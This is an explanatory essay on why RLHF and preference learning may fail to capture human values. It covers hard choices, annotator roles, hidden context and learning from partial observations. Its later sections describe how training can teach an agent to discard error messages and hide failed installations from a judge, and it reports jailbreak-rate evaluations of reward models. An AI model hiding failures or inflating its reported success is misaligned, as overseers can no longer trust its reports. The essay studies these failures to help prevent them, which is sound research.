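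In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) describes this view as his longstanding best guess and then explains what bothers him about it. Choosing an idealisation process already requires values, which the process was supposed to supply. Different processes may also give different results, and so may different ways of choosing between processes. Finally, the view makes people too passive, as though their only task were to find out what some hypothetical self would say.

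Suppose someone deciding whether to leave a democratic country, where they risk poverty, for a rich one without political freedom could try out both lives first. They may come to see poverty as bearable if they start by living among political prisoners, or elections as a luxury if they start by going hungry. They learn the same facts in either order, and neither order involves an obvious mistake. A guide who had spent ten years in prison would probably steer them differently from one who had lost a child to hunger.

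The same problem arose earlier for full-information theories of well-being, which hold that what is good for you is what you would want for yourself if you fully knew what each of your possible lives would be like. David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) argues that nobody could know all of this at once. Part of living an Amish life, for instance, is not having known the alternatives, and someone who has sampled them can't experience that. If a person lived the lives one after another, each would affect how they experienced the next. Wiping their memory between lives would avoid this, but they would still have to recall all the lives fairly at the end. Connie Rosati added in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that anyone able to absorb so much might have a different character from yours, and you might have no reason to defer to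 them.

Of the several replies from defenders of idealisation, the most useful for a developer is that the choice between processes of reflection matters only where their conclusions differ. Any sensible process will conclude that a patient wants the correct dose. How far such agreement extends is uncertain. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* asks a related question, whether most people with power would converge on an accurate view of what makes the future good, even under reasonably good conditions. The philosopher Dale Dorsey gives a different reply in the abstract of a talk at the University of Michigan, arguing that both critics and defenders have overlooked how many different roles idealisation can play, and that subjectivists do need it, though not in the form most of them suppose.

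Carlsmith keeps a modest version, in which people who already value something can be wrong about how to get it, and reflection can correct them. Beyond that, they can give the verdicts of their hypothetical selves as much authority as they see fit, but they still have to decide. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly argue that an AI system could address ignorance by aiming at what people would want if they were better informed, but that this doesn't work for people whose values change because they have taken up a new way of life, since their later values are no better informed than their earlier ones.

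A developer who trains on "what people would think on reflection" must therefore choose a form of reflection. Where reasonable forms lead to different conclusions, that choice determines the outcome, and no amount of preference data can show that it was correct.

### Choices that create values

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that some choices have no best answer until somebody commits to one. In *Human in the Loop!*, she defines a hard choice as one between options that are comparable, though neither is better and they are not equally good, and she calls such options "on a par". Becoming a physician and becoming an architect might be an example. A standard test is to improve one option slightly. If the two careers were exactly equal, an extra $500 a year for the architect would make architecture the better choice, but for most people it wouldn't.

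No set of scores can represent a judge who has no preference between $A$ and $B$, prefers an improved option $A^+$ to $A$, but does not prefer $A^+$ to $B$. If $r(A) = r(B)$ and $A^+$ scores higher than $A$, then $A^+$ must score higher than $B$. The Bradley–Terry model represents an even split among judges as a tie, whether they found the two answers interchangeable or found them very different and struggled to choose between them.

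A sceptic will say that the person doesn't know yet which career is better. Chang replies that the options themselves rule out flipping a coin in a hard choice, but not when people face uncertainty, vagueness or options that can't be compared. The argument depends heavily on that intuition, and some people would happily flip a coin between two good careers.

On Chang's account, people instead commit or drift. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* gives the example of choosing a partner. Committing to Harry makes him the best person to spend a life with, while drifting into the relationship leaves him on a par with Tom and Dick. If commitment does create value, a model that correctly predicted the commitment would still be wrong to act as though the person had already made it, and the model could not make it for them. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) argue that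 the reasons commitment creates do not carry over to choices made by robots.

Annotators who must pick a winner cannot report that a choice is hard. Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026) argues that forcing a ranking on such options distorts people's values, and proposes teaching models to recognise hard choices and hand them back to people. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, doubts that agents as currently designed can recognise hard choices. Wang argues that agents that optimise several objectives at once cannot identify options that share no common measure. According to the Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*, Chang's group is trying a smaller step by prototyping an app that takes users through the values at stake in a decision and then asks what they are willing to commit to.

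### Judges with more time or more help

Developers could give judges more time to think, an AI assistant that points out flaws, or two assistants that argue opposite sides. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour treating people as using limited thinking time sensibly, which implies that decisions made after longer deliberation deserve more weight as evidence.

Help can improve a judge's accuracy. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), people answered questions about stories they had not read. They chose the right answer 60% of the time unaided, and 88% of the time after following a debate between two language models that had the text. But the stories determined which answers were right, and a judge deciding whether a reply to a grieving user was too blunt has no such text to check.

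Assisted verdicts have a better claim to authority when the help corrects something the judge would recognise as a mistake, such as overlooking that a recommended drug is dangerous in pregnancy. The claim is weaker when the help changes what the judge cares about. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note how hard it is to say which influences on a person's values are legitimate, and an assistant built by the developer is an influence from an interested party. To partly separate the two effects, researchers could give similar groups of judges assistants that raise the same considerations in different orders, or that start from opposite sides. If the groups reached the same verdict, reflection probably has a stable result on that question. If each group followed its assistant, the developer would be training indirectly on the assistants' opinions.

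Deliberation may also turn a non-attitude into an opinion. A judge who has spent an hour on a question may give the same answer for years afterwards. That answer is a valid preference, but nobody could have elicited it before the judge deliberated.

### What annotators are for

The discussion so far assumes that annotators report what they value. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles annotators might play, and "capturing" means something different for each.

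Under extension, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. OpenAI's InstructGPT researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they counted it against applicants for annotation work if the applicants agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Capturing values then means reproducing what the designers would say, so designers may overrule any annotator who gets it wrong, and shifts in an annotator's own tastes are noise. Screening annotators does not establish whether the designers themselves have settled views.

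When annotations serve as evidence, they help designers find out something that doesn't depend on the designers, either a fact, such as a safe dose, or what a community thinks, such as whether it finds a word offensive. For facts, Coyne would choose annotators with expertise and treat agreement among them as a good sign. For community views, annotators should represent the community, and the spread of opinion is part of what the developer wants to know. Capturing the target means getting the fact or the spread right, and the target exists independently of the annotators, who may be unreliable.

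Treating annotators' preferences as an authority is more like holding a vote. A representative group of annotators has some standing to decide how the system behaves, and its verdict gives designers a reason to act even if they think it mistaken. Coyne recommends this for politically controversial questions, such as whether a model should say who won a disputed election or decline to answer. Capturing the preferences then means carrying out the group's decision. An election remains valid even if some voters would have changed their minds a few days later, so constructed preferences are less damaging here than when preferences are treated as evidence. They still matter, because a group has hardly made a decision if it reverses its verdict when someone rewords the question.

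Coyne rules out the evidence model, leaving extension or authority, where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter. In these cases there may also be no settled computation, so someone has to decide, and it must be established who has the right to. Developers seldom tell annotators which role they have. InstructGPT's instructions asked for outputs that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which an annotator could take as a request for company policy, personal judgement or community standards. A dataset collected this way may mix all three.

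Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that annotators apply the norms of a role rather than report their own preferences. Developers typically ask annotators how well a response follows the instructions or whether it is harmful, and a vegetarian can judge a steak recipe excellent. A model trained on these choices learns some approximation of the norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target for alignment, and that a general-purpose system should instead live up to the ideal of a good assistant, which includes respecting other people's interests and leaving hard choices to the user. They add that the people affected should agree on what that ideal requires.

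If they are right, much of the evidence about wavering tastes matters less, because people can be clear about a norm even when their preferences are unclear. The computation also changes, since an annotator judging whether a reply was helpful has to work out what the user was trying to achieve and whether the reply brought it closer. But a norm can be unsettled too. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each may apply their own meaning consistently, so asking the same annotator twice would not reveal the disagreement. And if the standards of a good assistant depend on an agreement that society has yet to reach, the norm is not settled on the points still being negotiated.

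### A passing answer stored as a lasting value

Training produces a score for every response, whatever lay behind the data, and it can turn a slight, possibly temporary leaning into a fixed habit. Suppose judges choose a noncommittal reply about a celebrity over the alternative 60% of the time, mostly because of how the question happened to strike them. If the starting model is equally likely to give either reply, the best policy gives the noncommittal one 69% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$ and 98% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$.

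Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, treats this fixity as the main defect of RLHF and related methods. Spizzirri objects to closure, the point at which a record of values stops updating in response to the life it is supposed to govern. Transparency is one of the paper's examples. Annotators reward clear explanations, and a model later becomes able to give clear explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answer. People then need to distinguish clarity from faithfulness, but the earlier judgements don't record that difference.

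Developers can respond by collecting new judgements. Spizzirri answers that new judgements are still made in the old vocabulary. This seems too strong, since annotators learn new distinctions along with everyone else and developers can ask about them. But someone has to notice that a new distinction is needed, and the model keeps applying the old ones until it is retrained. Spizzirri accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for a bounded tool under outside supervision. The danger is greater for systems that act on their own and change the circumstances in which people formed their judgements.

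Because of this gap, on questions where the same judges change their answers between sessions or with the wording, the model will give one answer more consistently than they do, and will keep giving it after their answers have changed. Looking for such questions costs little. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that repeating 5% of the items in a 10,000-annotation job would add $250 to a $5,000 bill.

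## When the data leave out what the judgement depended on

A judge may choose a response because of something missing from the training data, such as the judge's income or a neighbour's consent to a noisy party. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such information hidden context. They write the judge's utility as $u(a,z)$, where $a$ is the learning algorithm's input (for a chat model, the prompt and the response) and $z$ is everything else that affects the judgement. The value of $z$ varies between judgements, but the algorithm must assign a single score to each $a$.

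Many things that affect a judge's choice are missing from the learner's input, and any of them can be $z$. One is the annotator's identity, since developers usually pool everyone's choices anonymously. Others are circumstances such as the day of the week, or a random slip of attention. $z$ can also be the question the annotator was answering. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, for example, half the comparisons concern which response is more helpful and half which is less harmful. Long reasoning adds to $z$ only if it draws on facts outside the record. A separate problem arises when the judges themselves lack information about what the AI did.

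### Win rates in place of values

Suppose each judge picks the response with the higher utility, given their own $z$. The probability $p(a,b)$ that $a$ beats $b$ is then the share of contexts in which $u(a,z)$ exceeds $u(b,z)$, with ties counting half. The Borda count of a response is its average probability of beating the alternatives. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses exactly by Borda count when data are unlimited and every pair appears equally often.

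The proof is short if we leave out a small regularisation term. At the minimum of the loss, a slight change in any one score makes no difference. For the learned score $\hat u(a)$ this condition is

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(\hat u(a) - \hat u(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c).$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for $a$ when $a$ is compared once with each other response, and the right side is the true expected number. Adding $\sigma(0) = \tfrac12$ to both sides turns the left side into $F(\hat u(a))$, where $F(t) = \sum_c \sigma(t - \hat u(c))$ and the sum includes every response, even $a$. $F$ is the same for every response and always increases with $t$, so a response with more expected wins must have a higher score.

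*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) extends the result to DPO, whose implicit reward also follows the Borda count. Neither method ranks responses by expected utility, the average of $u(a,z)$ over the hidden contexts, because both count every win equally, however much the judge cared.

### The student-aid example

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Most users are well off and would rather see something else.

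An example with invented utilities shows how training can favour the content with lower expected utility. For 80% of users, aid information is worth 0 and other content is worth 1. For the remaining 20%, aid information is worth 10 and other content is worth 0. The expected utility is $0.2 \times 10 = 2$ for aid information and $0.8 \times 1 = 0.8$ for other content. But other content wins 80% of the comparisons, so its learned score is higher by $\ln(0.8/0.2) = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$. If the starting model gives both kinds of content equally often, the best policy gives aid information 6% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$, and about once in a million responses with $\beta = 0.1$.

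More comparisons of the same kind would only make the 80% estimate more precise. Every choice would be the same if aid information were worth 0.1 to the poorer students instead of 10, but providing that information has the higher expected utility only if it is worth more than 4 to them.

Errors by the judges do not solve the problem either, although a single judge's errors would reveal the size of each gap. If all users chose with Bradley–Terry probabilities, the richer ones would pick other content 73.1% of the time and the poorer ones almost never. Overall, other content would win 58.5% of comparisons, which implies a lead of 0.34 points. A population of identical users who each valued other content 0.34 points more would produce the same data.

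Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no algorithm can always recover the order of the expected utilities from such comparisons alone, however many it has. Their proof assumes judges who never err, and Shirali and colleagues extend it to any continuous model of choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the learned order can be wrong even when the majority prefers the option with higher expected utility in every pair, so the problem is not limited to cases where a majority outvotes a minority with stronger preferences.

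Hidden context is often harmless, though. If it adds independent random variation with the same distribution to each response's utility, the learned order matches the order of expected utilities under mild conditions. The student-aid example doesn't meet this requirement because the variation is far larger for one kind of content than for the other.

Expected utility may also be the wrong standard. Borda count tends to shrink extreme utilities, and *The Sign Estimator* similarly criticises standard training for giving weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little. But Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Comparing how strongly different people feel is also difficult, because the Bradley–Terry model would treat someone who answers very consistently as someone who cares a lot. These doubts are much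 weaker when $z$ is a fact about one person's situation. A doctor who does not know whether a patient is allergic to a drug has to consider how bad the reaction would be as well as how likely it is.

Borda count can also reward dishonesty, a problem known from voting theory. An annotator who wants response A to beat its close rival B can help A by choosing a much worse response, C, over B, which lowers B's average.

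### What the best-fitting scores are

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes what Bradley–Terry training finds when its assumptions fail. Each set of scores implies a choice probability for every pair. Training picks the set whose probabilities are closest to the true ones, measured by the average KL divergence over pairs, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. If some set of scores reproduces the true probabilities exactly, training on unlimited data recovers those probabilities for the pairs that judges compared.

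Scores can fit the choices exactly even when the data leave out something the judgement depended on. The student-aid example has only two responses, so a score gap of $\ln 4$ reproduces the choices exactly.

When no exact fit exists, the result depends on which pairs the developer collected. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user and three responses. The first type values the responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the second at 3, 9 and 4, so the second response has the highest average. DPO ranks it highest when the third response makes up 2% of the sampled responses, but at 4% it ranks the first response highest, even with infinite data.

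To see how common such reversals might be, Shirali and colleagues estimated utilities from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top answer for 136 (9%). The questions had a few fixed answers, and the utilities came from a statistical model, so the percentages are only a rough guide to chat data.

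Pooling judges can also produce choices that no scores can reproduce. Suppose a third of judges rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Each judge is consistent, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Scores that matched these proportions would have to put A above B, B above C, and C above A, each by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, which is impossible.

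In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) use a cycle with these proportions to study how much detail a reward model should represent. If the network's internal representation does not distinguish A from C, both get the same score and the network misses a real preference. If it distinguishes all three, its scores cannot fit the cycle. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's avoidable loss into these two parts and prove a similar result for DPO. In experiments with ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgements of chatbot dialogues, adding dimensions to the representation reduced the loss from missed distinctions but increased the loss from cycles. The total was often lowest at an intermediate size.

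That last finding is probably due partly to how the scores were fitted. A finer representation can always copy the scores of a coarser one, so with perfect fitting the total would never rise. In the three-response cycle, the best scores are equal for all three responses under either representation, and the loss is the same. The extra detail lets the model distinguish the responses, but it still fails to rank them, and a larger network does not fix that.

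Instead of scoring responses, a developer could train a model that takes two responses and predicts which one judges will prefer. Such a general preference model can represent cycles, but *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) shows that it may need more annotations. Ten responses make 45 pairs, and an unrestricted model has to learn each pair separately, whereas a score for one response draws on all nine comparisons that involve it. The extra flexibility would not help the students, because the model would learn the 80% accurately but learn nothing about the stakes.

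### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each response a range of possible scores. In one version the network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each response, and predicts that $a$ beats $b$ with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible scores. A response that some contexts favour and others condemn should get a wide spread.

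They tested both versions on HH-RLHF, without giving the models information about whether an annotator had been judging helpfulness or harmlessness. The test used jailbreak prompts, written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, and each prompt had one safe and one harmful response. The jailbreak rate is the share of these prompts for which a reward model scores the harmful response higher. Helpfulness accuracy is how often the model gives the higher score to the response that annotators judged more helpful on ordinary prompts.

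| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| List of scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| List of scores, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

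On its own, learning a distribution raised the jailbreak rate. The improvement came from risk aversion, which here meant ranking responses by the first percentile of their distribution instead of the mean. A harmful response that scores well for helpfulness and very badly for harmlessness has a wide spread, so its first percentile is low. The rates measure how reward models rank prepared responses, and a chatbot trained against these models might behave differently.

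The method was better at detecting that something was missing. In the mean-and-spread version, the visible text accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the combined data. A developer could treat such a drop as a warning of hidden context without knowing what that context was.

Risk aversion suits HH-RLHF because one of the two hidden objectives works as a veto. It would not help the student-aid chatbot, where the worst outcome for either kind of content is 0. Using the mean would not help either, because in this version whichever of two responses wins most of their comparisons always has the higher mean. The formula also treats the two responses' scores as independent, although the same annotator, with the same income, judges both.

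### What a split vote can mean

Judges may split evenly between two responses because they are all wavering, because half firmly prefer each response, or because none of them has a preference but they have to choose. A developer might average the choices in the first case, personalise the model in the second, and have the model ask a question in the third. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish these cases, because they show only which way the group leans overall. Even a 70:30 majority could arise when 60% of judges have no preference, if those judges split evenly by chance and the other 40% all choose the winner.

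Two changes to data collection supply the missing information. Letting judges abstain shows how many have no preference, and asking the same judge twice separates lasting differences between judges from one judge's inconsistency. Suppose two judges disagree half the time, but a judge contradicts their own earlier answer only 20% of the time. The 30-point gap then comes from lasting differences between judges. Repeating items, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend, would measure how often judges contradict themselves. This calculation assumes that remembering the first answer doesn't influence the second. Saravanan and colleagues tested the calculation only on simulated data.

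Offering a third response can reveal disagreement without repeats. Suppose half of users like long answers and half like short ones, equally strongly. Every pair drawn from a long, a medium and a short answer then splits 50:50, as if nobody cared about length. If users instead pick their favourite of the three, an indifferent population chooses each a third of the time. In the divided population, if each step in length is worth three points, the medium answer gets less than 5% of the choices and the others get about 48% each.

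*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) uses mirror-image tastes of this kind to prove that one pairwise choice per user cannot identify the distribution of tastes, even with infinitely many users. By a theorem the paper takes from econometrics, one choice among three per user is enough if each person's score is a weighted sum of known features, the responses vary enough in those features, and which responses a user sees does not depend on the user's tastes. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves a parallel result for utilities that follow a joint normal distribution. Best-of-three choices can reveal whether people who like one response also tend to like another, but pairwise choices cannot.

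Extracting this information is harder than proving that it exists. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and collected one choice from each user. Their method predicted the preferences of each opposed group 58.4% of the time with three-way choices, compared with 51.5% and 55.0% with pairs. Models trained with the true group labels reached 76.0% and 77.3%. Even with three-way choices, researchers can infer the strength of people's preferences only through the assumed pattern of errors.

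Shirali and colleagues take another approach, in which a representative of every type of user judges each pair. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds that they all choose $a$ rather than all choose $b$ equal $e$ raised to the sum of their utility differences. On a panel of four richer students and one poorer student, suppose each of the four prefers other content by one point and the fifth prefers aid information by ten. Aid information then leads by six points in total, or 1.2 per person, which is the gap between 2 and 0.8. With a total lead of six, unanimous panels would favour aid information by about 400 to 1.

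Only about one panel in 190 would be unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of user, any DPO-style loss that reliably finds the best policy must discard every case of disagreement. In their test on HH-RLHF prompts, with simulated users who preferred long, short or medium-length text, the unanimity method raised DPO's agreement with the average utility from 67.4% to 71.7%. An approximate correction needs only pairs of judgements that the developer knows came from the same person.

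### Reward models for particular people and contexts

A developer can try to observe the hidden context instead of averaging over it. In *MiCRo*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) train several reward models on ordinary comparisons, with a router that sets the weight of each model for a given prompt. In a second stage, the router also receives context, such as a user's instructions, demographic details or history, along with a small number of comparisons labelled with that context. Reward models that predict these comparisons well gain weight. The first stage uses only anonymous pairs, so it may not find the real groups, given what Chidambaram and colleagues proved. The method therefore depends heavily on the labelled comparisons in the second stage.

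*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) describes a model that infers a new person's reward from a few of their own comparisons. In this model, everyone's score depends on the same known features, and only the weights differ. Models with several specialised components may also handle a varied pool of annotators better. In *PrefMoE* (2026), which scores step-by-step behaviour instead of chat responses, such a model performed about equally well with 10 annotators and with 100, while a single-encoder model got much worse.

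These systems need comparisons that are relevant to the question at hand. Chidambaram and colleagues point out that identifying one person's preferences from pairs takes at least as many suitably different comparisons as the reward function has parameters, and realistic reward functions have a great many. A few choices between essay drafts would show little about whether a student needs financial aid.

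Personal reward models also work best when the hidden context is a stable fact about the person. A householder's past choices cannot show whether the neighbours have agreed to tonight's party. Someone has to supply that fact, either unasked or in reply to a clarifying question. Once it is in the prompt, it is part of $a$ rather than $z$, and even a standard reward model can use it.

If a student never mentions family income, a response that includes one line about the grant alongside other content may seem a safe compromise. Suppose it is worth 0.9 to the richer students and 9 to the poorer ones. Its expected utility is 2.52, the highest of the three responses. It would still lose 80% of its comparisons with a response that left the grant out, so standard training would rank it lower.

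## When beliefs and reasoning errors stand between values and feedback

The student-aid chatbot failed because users knew something about themselves that the learning algorithm had no access to. A judge can also lack information that the AI has. An AI agent may have access to everything it did on someone's computer, while the judge sees only a log file. Judges can rate only what they believe happened, and they may also reason badly about what they want. Either problem would support the second half of premise 2, that feedback distorts the values behind it. More feedback of the same kind would then repeat the distortion.

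### Rating what seems to have happened

Lang and colleagues model a judge who sees part of what an agent did. Let $s$ be the full sequence of states the agent passed through, $G(s)$ its true return, and $o$ what the judge observes. The judge forms a belief $B(s \mid o)$, which gives a probability to each sequence that might lie behind the observation. The value the judge puts on the observation is the average return under that belief:

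$$(BG)(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\, G(s).$$

One can treat $B$ as a matrix with a row for each observation and a column for each sequence, so $BG$ is an ordinary matrix product. The judge chooses between two observations with Bradley–Terry probabilities, using the averages in $BG$ as scores.

Standard RLHF treats each choice as a comparison of what actually happened. Suppose each sequence $s$ always produces the same observation $O(s)$. With unlimited data, RLHF then learns

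$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = (BG)(O(s)),$$

up to a constant. This is how good $s$ looks to the judge. Reinforcement learning maximises $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$ over the policy's behaviour, when it should maximise $J(\pi)$, the average of $G$.

In the paper's main example, an agent installs a graphics driver and then may try to install CUDA, a software toolkit that needs the driver. It can use the normal command, which logs successes and failures, or add a suffix that discards error messages. The driver is worth 1 point and CUDA 10. A failed CUDA installation loses 5 points, and concealing the failure subtracts a further $r$, which is 1 here. If only the driver appears in the log, the judge can't tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failure. Suppose the judge thinks the two equally likely.

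| What happened after the driver | What the log shows about CUDA | True return | Judge's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed, with either command | Success | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, normal command | Error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, errors discarded | Nothing | −5 | −2 |
| Agent stopped | Nothing | 1 | −2 |

If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the normal command has an average return of 3.5, which the judge estimates correctly. The command that discards errors has an average return of 3, but the judge estimates it at 4.5, so RLHF selects it.

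### Hiding failures and proving successes

Lang and colleagues define two errors for each sequence. The overestimation error $E^+(s)$ is the amount by which $G_{\text{obs}}(s)$ exceeds $G(s)$, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error $E^-(s)$ is the amount by which $G_{\text{obs}}(s)$ falls short of $G(s)$, or zero if it doesn't. Their averages under a policy $\pi$ are $\bar E^+(\pi)$ and $\bar E^-(\pi)$, and $\pi^*$ is a policy that is best by the true measure $J$.

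- A policy $\pi$ shows deceptive inflation if $\bar E^+(\pi) > \bar E^+(\pi^*)$ and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) > J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*)$. It makes the judge overestimate more, and looks better.
- It shows overjustification if $\bar E^-(\pi) < \bar E^-(\pi^*)$ and $J(\pi) < J(\pi^*)$. It corrects the judge's underestimates, but at the cost of doing the job worse.

Scott Emmons, one of the paper's co-authors, explained the two behaviours to Filan with childhood memories in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. A boy who would rather be playing can sweep dirt under the couch, which is deceptive inflation. Or he can carry a broom the long way round, through the living room where his parents are trying to watch television. They learn that he is cleaning, but the cleaning takes longer and he blocks the screen.

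The main theorem concerns a policy that is best by $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not by $J$, when $\pi^*$ is not best by $J_{\text{obs}}$. If observations are deterministic, such a policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is short. Since $G_{\text{obs}} - G = E^+ - E^-$ for every sequence, averaging gives

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi).$$

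The wrong policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than $\pi^*$. Its $\bar E^+ - \bar E^-$ must therefore be higher, so it must have a higher $\bar E^+$ or a lower $\bar E^-$.

Discarding error messages is a case of deceptive inflation. The judge overestimates the command that does this by 1.5 points on average, but evaluates the normal command correctly. RLHF would select the normal command only if a hidden failure looked worse to the judge than a reported one. This requires the probability $p_H$ that the judge assigns to concealment to exceed $5/(5+r)$, which is about 83% when $r = 1$. The threshold falls to 50% when $r = 5$, because a judge who strongly dislikes concealment will give a silent log a low score at a lower $p_H$.

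A judge's suspicion causes a different failure, called overjustification, when CUDA is unlikely to install. If installation works one time in ten, the agent should stop after the driver, for a return of 1. But the log then shows no CUDA output, and a judge who is 90% sure that this means a hidden failure values it at −4.4. The same judge correctly values trying the normal command at −2.5, its average return, so RLHF teaches the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail in order to show that it hid nothing.

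If the chance of success is above zero but below one in three, RLHF does not lead to the right policy, however suspicious the judge is. An agent that tries CUDA and discards errors leaves either a visible success or the same silent log as an agent that stops, so on average the judge rates it higher than the agent that stops.

Neither definition mentions an intention to deceive. Emmons told Filan that this omission was deliberate, because an agent can learn by trial and error to do whatever gives judges a flattering impression. Emmons also sees some good in overjustification, since the same training that rewards an agent for hiding its failures also rewards it for showing what it did well.

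A judge who is well calibrated before training can still be wrong afterwards. Suppose that half of the silent logs conceal a failure before training, so the judge's estimate of −2 is right on average. Once RLHF has taught the agent to discard errors, every silent log conceals a failure, and the true average is −5. Lang and colleagues note that $J_{\text{obs}}$ would equal $J$ if the judge knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly about it, but judges give their ratings before that policy exists.

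### Why DPO is no way out

DPO is fitted to the same choices as a reward model, and its loss has no term for what the judge saw. Lang and colleagues extend their result to DPO through inverse preference learning, a more general method that converges to a policy maximising whatever implicit reward best matches the judgements. When the judgements are based on partial observations, that reward is $G_{\text{obs}}$.

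The KL penalty weakens the effect in both methods, because the theorem describes a policy that maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$ alone. In the case where CUDA installs half the time, discarding errors looks one point better. If the starting model uses the two commands equally often and $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy under the penalty discards errors 88% of the time.

All this is easiest to picture with an agent whose work happens out of sight. A person who rates a chat reply can usually read every word of it, but Emmons told Filan that limited thinking also motivated the model. A chess program that searches ten times as many positions as its opponent has, in effect, access to facts the opponent can't see. A judge may read a whole mathematical proof and be unable to tell whether it is valid. Lang and colleagues do not formalise this reading, but it brings their result closer to the five-step argument,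 because the judge in such a case lacks the result of a computation.

### What remains unknown when the belief is known

RLHF goes wrong by ignoring $B$, but even a developer who knew $B$ exactly might not be able to recover $G$. The choices determine $BG$ up to a constant, and different return functions can have the same averages under $B$.

Let $\Gamma$ be the map that takes a reward for each state and adds the rewards along a sequence to give its return. Its image, $\operatorname{im}\Gamma$, contains every return function that some assignment of rewards can produce. The kernel of $B$, written $\ker B$, contains every change to the returns that averages to zero under the judge's belief, whatever the judge observes. Lang and colleagues prove that another return function $\tilde G$ leads to exactly the same choices as $G$ if and only if

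$$\tilde G = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker B \cap \operatorname{im}\Gamma,$$

where $c$ is a constant. They call the set $\ker B \cap \operatorname{im}\Gamma$ the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the choices determine $G$ up to a constant, as in the fully observed case. Otherwise no number of comparisons can single out the right return function.

The ambiguity is dangerous in the CUDA example, where a successful installation produces the same log with either command. Suppose the judge thinks that 80% of such logs come from the normal command and 20% from the one that discards errors. Both successes have a true return of 11. If the first return were lowered to 1 and the second raised to 51, the judge's average would still be $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 51 = 11$, so the judge would make the same choices. But an agent trained on the altered returns would always discard errors.

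Sometimes the judge's ratings resolve the ambiguity even though the judge is unsure what the agent did. In the paper's second example, an agent installs Python and then, optionally, NumPy, a library for numerical work. The default command is silent when NumPy installs successfully, so silence may mean that the installation succeeded or that the agent never tried. A verbose command reports successes too, but produces a log that the judge would rather not read. The judge's ratings of the other logs determine the value of stopping after Python, and the value of a silent success then follows from the rating of the silent log.

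Lang and colleagues tested both examples with a simulated judge, and compared standard RLHF with a version that had the correct $B$.

| Task | Chance of success | Judge's belief about a silent log | Standard RLHF | RLHF with the correct $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% that it conceals a failure | Discards errors | Discards errors |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% that it conceals a failure | Tries the normal command | Stops after the driver (best) |
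| NumPy | 50% | 90% that NumPy installed | Stops after Python | Uses the default command (best) |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% that NumPy installed | Uses the verbose command | Uses the default command (best) |

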